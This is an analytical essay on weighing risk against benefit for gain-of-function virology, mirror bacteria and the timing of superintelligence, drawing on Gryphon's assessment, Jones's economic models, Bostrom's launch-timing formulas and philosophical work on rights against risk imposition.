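A mutation that makes one strain more transmissible may do nothing in another. Critics regard this as a reason to stop the experiments. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who works on flu surveillance at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, argued that it was a reason to continue until scientists could predict a mutation's effect in a given strain. Fouchier added that critics were expecting a lot from papers published only in 2012, given that two long pauses had interrupted the follow-up work. The epidemiologist Christophe Fraser replied that nobody disputed the value of basic science, and that the question was whether to begin with experiments far riskier than others in the field.

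The microbiologist Ronald Atlas pointed out that basic research often pays off in ways nobody foresaw, so its long-term benefits cannot be counted in advance. In *The value of virological research in wildlife*, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) make a similar point about the search for unknown animal viruses. They object to a study that judged the search partly by whether it sped up vaccine development. They are right that a narrow measure can miss real benefits. But safe basic research also has unforeseen benefits, and it competes for the same grants. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to fund basic research in general, but not to choose a dangerous experiment over a safe one.

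The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric had a more specific reply. His team and others had tested whether bat coronaviruses could infect human cells, using virus particles that merely carried the bat viruses' spike proteins. This safer method, combined with computer predictions of protein structure, confirmed that one virus could. Researchers identified another only when they built live hybrid viruses. An existing vaccine and an antibody treatment for SARS, a related disease, failed against both. The safer method had therefore missed something useful, and anyone who recommends an alternative should check what it would miss. But Baric's example doesn't support every experiment in the field. He told the same workshop that he would not try to make coronaviruses spread more easily, even if he had a perfect animal model.

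Safer methods of studying bird flu have since improved a great deal. In *Deep mutational scanning of H5 hemagglutinin to inform influenza virus surveillance*, Dadonaite, Ahn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of every possible single mutation in the protein that an H5 virus uses to enter cells. They used pseudoviruses, which carry this protein but can enter a cell only once. Pseudoviruses contain none of the virus's other genes and cannot cause disease, according to *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution*, a 2025 paper on human flu. The H5 study identified mutations that improve binding to the human type of receptor. It also found that antibodies raised by a candidate vaccine were less effective at neutralising some recent strains.

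Surveillance teams can use results from pseudoviruses much as defenders of the ferret experiments hoped to use the ferret data. Pseudoviruses do not show whether a whole virus would spread through the air, and the ferret experiments helped to show which properties are worth measuring. Still, another ferret experiment adds less as safer methods become more capable.

### The Gryphon assessment

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for the most disputed experiments. The National Institutes of Health then gave Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess their risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon collected the published arguments on both sides, contacted their authors, and compared each claimed benefit with what other methods could achieve. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*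 (Casagrande, 2016), by the project's leader, summarises the results. The table lists three of the benefits for influenza and the danger that each kind of experiment adds.

| Change to the virus | Benefit compared with other methods | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in eggs or cells | The only near-term way to improve vaccine production | More infections among staff, but only at concentrations researchers rarely need |
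| Resistance to antiviral drugs | Essential for developing and approving new drugs | Worse outbreaks in rich countries, which stockpile antivirals |
| Easier spread of bird flu between mammals | Helps experts decide which wild viruses to prepare for, though other data contribute more | A much higher chance of a pandemic |

Other data can largely provide the benefits of the experiments that most increase the risk of a pandemic, while work on vaccine production has a strong benefit and adds little danger. A ban on everything called gain-of-function research would therefore give up substantial benefits for little extra safety. Research on drug resistance is harder to judge because it has no substitute in developing new drugs, yet resistance is the only change Casagrande found to significantly increase the risk from strains that have already caused pandemics.

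Gryphon modelled accidents in numbers but described benefits in words such as "critical" and "helpful," so its assessment can show which experiments have substitutes, but not how many lives any of them would save. At the workshop, Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine researcher at Novartis, cited an estimate that each week sooner that manufacturers had supplied the US with vaccine in the 2009 flu pandemic would have prevented another 300,000 to 430,000 cases. That is strong evidence for making vaccines faster, but Dormitzer also said that producing the yearly vaccine does not rely on highly transmissible, highly virulent strains.

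The benefits would also reach people unequally. Laurie Garrett, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the workshop that poor people had never received vaccines in time during any epidemic, and that most of the world would get nothing from this research. Schultz-Cherry replied that more research could make it cheap to assess new viruses everywhere. That is possible, but it depends on further progress and funding, while an escaped virus would reach poor countries either way.

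In July 2026 the US government stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." ASPR (2026), the preparedness office of the US health department, published the policy, which acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures. According to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

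### Mirror life

Mirror life is an easier case, because almost nobody claims a large benefit for it. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists may one day be able to build one.

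In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, which some of them had hoped to make themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones, so it might infect people, animals and plants without triggering an effective defence. The viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it, many predators might be unable to digest it, and it could live on nutrients that have no mirror form. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

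They weigh this against a short list of benefits. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly ignores them. A mirror bacterium might manufacture such molecules, but chemists can make them in other ways. It might also serve as a living treatment, but there are alternatives to that too. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend stopping work aimed at mirror bacteria and placing no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules.

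The danger from mirror organisms is unproven. Speakers at a 2026 National Academies workshop stressed how uncertain the science is, and one suggested that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from reproducing itself. But we don't need a precise estimate of the risk to decide. When a safer route offers nearly all of the benefit, even a modest chance of a worldwide disaster is enough to reject the dangerous one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and so a strong reason to keep them.

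Opinion on mirror cells changed quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million for work towards them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Contributors to Think Global Health know of no research that still aims to create mirror bacteria. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has called for a worldwide moratorium, and the US funding policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, as the CITI Program notes, and no binding international ban exists.

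Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, but it makes one easier to imagine. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, also describes the benefits of the safer route, reporting that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line on the path to a mirror bacterium, because some of the techniques that would lead to one also produce useful molecules.

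### Which benefits of AI need the riskiest systems?

AI has a much stronger claim to large benefits than mirror life, and researchers have already measured some of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial did not show how many deaths AI prevents.

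AI has also improved hurricane forecasting. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. An extra day of warning can save lives if people are able to leave.

Both systems do one specialised job. Neither needs to write software, improve itself or act on its own in the world, so both would stay in use if developers stopped racing to build superintelligence. Stopping might slow work on their successors a little, since specialised and general systems share researchers, chips and methods. General-purpose models already on the market have many more uses, but their benefits do not justify building far more powerful ones either. Even Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, so people could keep using them while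 developers hold off on building more powerful ones.

Supporters of superintelligence expect much more from it, such as cures for most diseases, slower ageing and an end to poverty. Without it, some of this might be impossible or take a century longer. But nobody has measured these benefits, and they have no more of a track record than the catastrophe does. Anyone who dismisses a 10% chance of extinction as guesswork cannot rely on an equally speculative estimate of lives saved. People who believe AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone should also take seriously the possibility that it could cure many diseases.

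### The argument that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year. Supporters of rapid AI development argue that each year of delay loses the lives the technology would have saved that year. If it could prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would lose 31 million lives. If it could prevent 1%, the loss would be 620,000. The argument deserves a serious answer even at the lower figure, because a later benefit cannot help people who have already died.

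People agree on the number of deaths but dispute the share that the technology would prevent. This share should exclude deaths that ordinary medicine or safer AI would prevent anyway. It should also exclude many deaths from diseases that doctors can already treat, such as malaria and tuberculosis, unless AI would help treatment reach the patients. Since everyone dies eventually, preventing a death means postponing it. A drug that gives a 90-year-old one more year and a vaccine that gives a child seventy more each prevent one death, so years of life gained are a better measure. Finally, the estimated benefit has to be multiplied by the chance that the technology works as its supporters hope.

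A discovery saves nobody until it reaches patients, so its benefit also depends on how long that takes. Dormitzer described a flu vaccine for which his team produced and checked the vaccine virus in about a week. They then needed months to reach the first large clinical trial, partly because of regulations. Faster discovery would have shortened only the first week.

Suppose that superintelligence would reduce deaths gradually, preventing 1% in its first year, 2% in its second, and so on up to 20%. If it arrives a year late, the share of deaths prevented is one percentage point lower in each of the next twenty years. The delay leads to 12.4 million more deaths in total, but only 620,000 in any one year. If safer research would prevent the full 20% from the eleventh year anyway, the additional deaths stop after ten years, at 6.2 million. The number would be smaller still if hospitals and regulators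 used the extra year to prepare, so that treatments spread faster once they arrived.

These figures assume that the technology causes no catastrophe. How to weigh delay against extinction is a separate question, but anyone who cites the 62 million should first say what share of those deaths only the risky technology would prevent, and when it would prevent them.

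## Comparing risk and benefit by expected welfare

The simplest comparison is of lives lost. Delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most 62 million lives, and extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The first number is about 0.76% of the second. On average, then, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

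This calculation depends on how much the delay lowers the risk, not on how high the risk is. If a year passes and nobody makes AI safer, a 50% risk stays at 50% and the delay saves no one. Suppose the risk starts at Hubinger's 10% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, and each of these reductions is large enough to justify a year's delay. The fourth year lowers it by 0.73, which is slightly too little.

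The threshold is lower if the benefit arrives gradually. In the earlier example, where a year's delay led to 12.4 million more deaths, the break-even cut is 0.15 percentage points.

If we count years of life instead of lives, the break-even cut in extinction risk may fall from three-quarters of a percentage point to about 0.3 points. Most people who die in a given year are old. If saving them would give each another 15 years, a year's delay would lose 0.93 billion years of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years in all. But if superintelligence could make old people young again, an 80-year-old would gain as many years from it as a 20-year-old, and the break-even cut would stay at three-quarters of a point.

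### What economic growth is worth

Besides saving lives, a technology can speed up economic growth. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. He published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* the next year.

In Jones's first model, a planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, compared with the 2% a year that Americans are used to, and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Jones also tries a 2% chance of extinction, and calls both extinction figures "completely made up."

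To decide whether to run the AI for one more year, the planner compares the extra growth with the lives at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the annual consumption per person of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from growth, so the planner switches the AI on. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so the planner never switches it on.

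As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less. At a 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with gamma (γ).

| γ | Welfare added by each doubling of consumption | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
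|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last doubling | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last doubling | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from six to ten, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is 67%. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches ten when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes four and a half years.

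The accepted risk falls so steeply because, when γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. At a γ of 2, a person's yearly welfare in Jones's units is 7 − 1/*c*. An average American is already at 6, and unlimited wealth could raise this only to 7. In a second model, Jones considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If the economy would otherwise not grow, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the gain without the AI, which lowers the limit to 7%.

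The welfare gain from longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% and also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a γ of 3. Most of the acceptable risk is due to the extra years of life. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year. Adding 1% mortality brings the total rate to 2%, so a constant yearly benefit is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. At the lower mortality, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times. A planner could therefore take a 25% risk of losing everything and break even on longer life alone.

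A developer who promises only economic growth can therefore justify a risk of a few per cent at most, unless people value a fiftieth doubling of their income as much as the first. The case for accepting a higher risk depends on medical advances, and Jones assumes, but does not show, that AI could halve mortality.

People would also disagree about the same gamble. At a γ of 2, a year of life is worth two and a half years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and thirteen to someone who consumes twice as much. The poorer person would run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while the richer one would refuse at 1%. Jones concludes that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, but this holds only if the growth reaches the poor.

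### What safety is worth

In both of Jones's models, the planner can use the AI or give it up, but cannot make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much is worth spending to lower the risk. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. As a rough comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

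The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and at most half of it is avoidable. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. These results exclude the welfare of future generations. When Jones includes one future generation as large as today's population, the best level in his main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

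The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, because nobody has measured how much a given sum lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. But the calculation shows that a benefit large enough to outweigh a 1% risk may still not justify taking it, if the developer could have cut the risk to 0.67% at a price worth paying.

### A rule for people alive today

In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), longer life is the only benefit. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped find the gap in the collider safety argument, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

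Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice, his models cover people alive today. The alternative is an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who might come to exist. Extinction would be terrible for those it kills on either view, but the loss of all later generations makes it worse only on the impersonal view.

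His rule starts from a fact about averages. If someone's chance of dying is the same every year, their average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance, so a 2.5% yearly chance means 40 years. Write m₀ for yearly mortality without superintelligence and m₁ for yearly mortality after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Without superintelligence, a person can expect q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. After a successful launch they can expect q₁/m₁. If P is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the better expectation when

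(1 − P) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

or, rearranged, when

P < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life today. He supposes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise this limit to 67%.

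If success would make someone's remaining life *k* times as valuable, the highest risk they should accept is 1 − 1/*k*. In the 97% case, *k* is 35. For someone who expects their life to become only 10% better, the limit is about 9%. The arithmetic is sound. The extreme result comes from the figure of 1,400 years and from the assumption that the 1,400th year is worth as much as the first.

### When to launch

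The rule compares launching now with never launching. But surgery may become safer, and a patient may do better to wait. Suppose that a share *d* of people die each year and that safety research removes a share *s* of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year costs those who die their chance of a successful launch, a loss of *d* × (1 − P). It also lowers everyone's risk of a failed launch by *s* × P. The two are equal when

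P = d/(d + s)

Waiting gives higher expected welfare than launching only if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold. If 2.5% of people die each year and each year of safety research removes 10% of the risk, the threshold is 20%. Bostrom's exact formula, which also allows for deaths after a successful launch, gives 19%.

The next table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The columns show the risk of launching today, and each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

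| Assumption | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each additional year adds a little less value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

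Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the promised centuries of life are far in the future, while an early death is near. A better quality of life after launch favours a shorter wait, because each year of waiting is lived at the lower quality. Under all four assumptions together, someone who starts from a 50% risk launches after 8.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 21%. If safety research does not reduce the risk, the same person launches immediately at a 50% risk and never launches at 80%.

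These waiting times are too short, because the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the real one. Bostrom derives it from an average of 40 remaining years of life, which treats a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die this year. The real rate is 0.76%, or 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. Most people can be fairly confident of surviving the next decade, so they lose little from a short delay. At the real death rate, the risk level at which launching becomes worthwhile falls from 20% to 7%. In the first row of the table, the best waiting time when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to about ten years.

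The allowance for diminishing returns is also mild. It rests on health research in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power of about 0.74, so doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable. Without discounting, someone with those values and 40 years left would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to live 80 more. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Many of those who would refuse the coin flip would surely refuse a 40% chance of death too.

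In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once a working system exists, because researchers can then test it. Bostrom supposes that they would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the following year. If the system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, the best pause before launch is about nine months when the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years when it starts at 50%. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and pausing just before using it. He gives reasons to expect faster progress once the system exists, but no measurements. Without that speedup, a late pause has no special advantage over an early one.

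If tests can show how dangerous a particular system is, developers do better to base the launch decision on the results than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this works only if they are willing and able to hold back a system that fails the tests.

He also considers a medical advance that slows ageing without superintelligence. If people became confident that such an advance would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence for 50 years might make sense, since most people could expect to live to see it. He mentions that weaker or more specialised AI might provide the advance, but does not estimate how likely this is. His main results assume that people go on dying at today's rate until superintelligence is launched. They therefore leave out a reason to wait that applies to anyone who expects specialised AI to lengthen lives.

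The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Bostrom therefore concludes that a policy which gives extra weight to the worse off should favour an earlier launch. This conclusion weakens if a long life counts as good fortune. On the view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim, and they would rather wait. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that its supporters confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

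Bostrom acknowledges that his models leave out future generations and more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and that they assume one person could set the launch date. He lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong, including driving the work underground and turning into a permanent ban. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

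### What people value besides their own years

Häggström, the mathematician who devised the taxi example, finds those caveats inadequate in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the models measure people's well-being but mostly ignore their preferences. He writes that an ordinary person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would probably react to the question with disbelief. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

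Bostrom does discuss one such preference. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, so he expects such concerns roughly to cancel out. Häggström points out that this argument covers only people already alive. He cares about generations not yet born, who cannot cancel his concern by wanting an earlier launch for his sake.

A defender of the models could reply that people are confused and would, on reflection, want the longer life. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not object to all paternalism, but he objects to offering people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

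His claim about the ordinary person's answer is a guess, and answers to unfamiliar questions are unreliable guides to what people want. Someone who has never thought about heart surgery might also recoil from a 5% risk of dying during the operation, then accept it once the doctor explains the alternative. Even without an exact survey, we can see how such a preference would matter. Suppose people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Extinction is then twice as bad, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.38 percentage points, instead of 0.76. This calculation still counts only the preferences of people who exist, so even a person-affecting view can give some weight to the future.

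### The case for the person-affecting view

The person-affecting view is concerned with what is best for billions of strangers, including the oldest, sickest and poorest, so some critics are mistaken to treat it as selfishness. The main argument for it is that an act can be wrong only if it has a victim. If a couple decide not to have a child, nobody is deprived of a life, because the child never exists. But people who die during a delay do exist, and each of them loses something.

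A second argument rests on the number of future lives. Häggström quotes a claim that Bostrom made in 2013, when he took the impersonal view, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For this to be true, the future must contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. The 8.2 billion people now alive would be less than a millionth of that total, and a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice by them. Häggström is concerned about future generations, but he wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

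A strict person-affecting view that counts only well-being implies that there would be nothing to regret if everyone now alive had a long and happy life but was the last generation. Most people would regret it, and governments already plan for the distant future when they bury nuclear waste. A decision-maker can give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive.

The person-affecting view does not always favour speed. Jones's 2025 calculation ignores future generations and still supports heavy spending on safety. The view supports an early launch at high risk only for someone who also believes that success would bring very long lives, that nothing safer could bring them, and that further delay would do little to reduce the risk.

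### How counting future generations reverses the result

On an impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes every life that would have followed, as well as the lives of those it kills. Suppose humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, so the cut would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom himself had argued along these lines in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), concluding that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

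The reversal also changes how we should compare extinction with other disasters. In Jones's models and Bostrom's, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual faces the same risk. On an impersonal view, the chance of extinction is far worse, because there would still be later generations if only 10% of people died. Jones acknowledges that many people share this instinct and that it could justify accepting less risk than his models allow.

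On the impersonal view, waiting is still risky because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. The formula for when to launch still applies if *d* stands for the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pathogen, instead of the yearly death rate. If that chance is 0.1% and safety research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from a 20% risk, reaching that level takes nearly 30 years.

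Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. In the model, a government that fears its own destruction in a war loses more by waiting than humanity does, so it has reason to launch at a higher risk than would be best for everyone.

One of Jones's results appears to be an exception to the reversal. Jones's planner counts the welfare of people born later. When the planner discounts their welfare less, the highest acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite consumption, with a γ of 2, falls from 7% to 3% if the AI only makes people richer. If the AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But this planner must choose between launching now and never. If humanity could have the same longer lives after 30 years of safety research, almost all of those later generations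 would still receive them, so there would no longer be a reason to accept a 91% risk.

### The inputs that decide the answer

Much of the disagreement about timing is over how much a year of waiting loses and how much of the remaining risk it removes. The table combines these two numbers in the formula *d*/(*d* + *s*) to show the risk of extinction at which launching becomes better than waiting longer.

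| What a year of waiting loses | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the death rate Bostrom assumes | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.76%, the real death rate | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.1%, the chance of extinction from other causes in Binder's example | 9% | 2% | 1% |

The second row of the table replaces the assumed death rate with the real one, and the third also counts future generations. Each column to the right assumes that safety research will achieve more. The figures in the first two rows are upper limits, because they assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it succeeded. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a year of waiting would lose about a tenth as much, and the figures in the second row would be close to those in the third.

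Three other inputs matter when the choice is between launching the technology and giving it up for good. The first is how much better life would become. A person whose life would be twice as good can accept a risk of up to 50%, but one whose life would be a tenth better can accept only 9%. The second is whether the improvement comes as money or as extra years of life, because extra money soon stops adding much to welfare. The third is whether specialised AI or ordinary medicine could deliver most of the improvement anyway.

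Developers can estimate the speed of safety research better than they can the other inputs, but few publish a figure. A company that wants to launch at a 10% risk because people would die during a delay would have to show that another year of work would lower that risk by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point. This is hard to show because Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and a field without a plan may still have its largest safety gains ahead of it.

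## Asking whether each person exposed could object

Even if a company could show that launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy, some of the people exposed might still expect to lose by it. They could object, as the neighbours of Hansson's polluting factory could, because other people's gains would not help them.

Hansson gives another case in which expected deaths seem not to be all that matters. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after he has done the job. If the manager releases the gas into the air instead, each of 10,000 neighbours runs a 0.1% risk of death. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths sends in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending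 the repairman would be unfair and infringe his rights. Refusing adds about nine expected deaths, so the total clearly matters too. But a manager who sends the repairman owes him some justification, and the lower total may not be enough.

### The problem of paralysis

If people have a right not to be harmed, it seems natural that they also have a right not to be put at risk. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber turns out to be empty. The stranger is not harmed or even frightened, but the act still wrongs him, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called such cases "pure" risk impositions. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, compares them with making toast, which has perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. A right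 against all risk would forbid making toast and driving as well as Russian roulette. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

The obvious solution is to limit the right to risks above a cut-off, say one in 500,000, but Robert Nozick saw in 1974 that this fits badly with the usual idea of a right. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, even though the loss is tiny. If no loss is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities should be too small. A regulator can still choose a cut-off, but has to justify it by something other than the right itself.

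Any cut-off also gives wrong answers in some cases. Suppose a man has 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, one of which is loaded with a single bullet, and he picks one at random and fires it at his neighbour's head. The risk of death is one in 600,000, which is below the cut-off, but it would still be wrong to do this for fun. Smith takes another case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure, or in a river that flows past a million people, who would each have a one-in-a-million chance. With the same cut-off, the right forbids him to use the pond but not the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is about 63%. A cut-off on individual risk would therefore favour technologies that spread a small risk over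 a very large population.

McCarthy keeps the right not to be exposed to any risk but lets good reasons outweigh it. Smith objects that a wish for toast would then outweigh a neighbour's right, which makes the right look worthless. McCarthy also adopts Thomson's suggestion that intention explains the difference, since a person who plays Russian roulette means to create the risk and a person who makes toast does not. But the man's toaster might be broken, and someone might offer him a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. If he fired it, he would want only the toast, but his act would be hardly any better.

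Smith's own solution is to measure risk by both the probability of the harm and how much explanation it would need. If the neighbour dies in the game of roulette, his death needs no further explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be somewhere. But if he dies because someone made toast, we would ask about faulty wiring, a gas leak or a missing alarm. Smith proposes a right against harms that would be a normal result of the act in this sense.

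This separates roulette from toast, but it is harder to apply to new technology. Someone who shares Hubinger's worries will see a takeover as one of the normal results of building superintelligence without a plan for aligning it, while a sceptic such as Colin Fraser will think a takeover would need a lot of explanation. They disagree about normality for the same reasons they disagree about probability.

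Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can give an adequate account of the cut-off. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, balances people's right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reasons against their right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. This avoids paralysis because a general ban on small everyday risks would take away too much freedom, but it leaves open what counts as a sufficient reason for a large risk.

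### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson's answer, first published in 2003, depends on what the exposed person gets in return. He reaches it by correcting simpler rules. A rule that let a greater benefit to anyone justify a risk would allow some people to exploit others. Requiring that the greater benefit go to the exposed person would let her stop strangers from driving, since their trips don't benefit her. But she does benefit if everyone, including her, may drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when one person lives near a factory whose product she never uses, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes what she buys.

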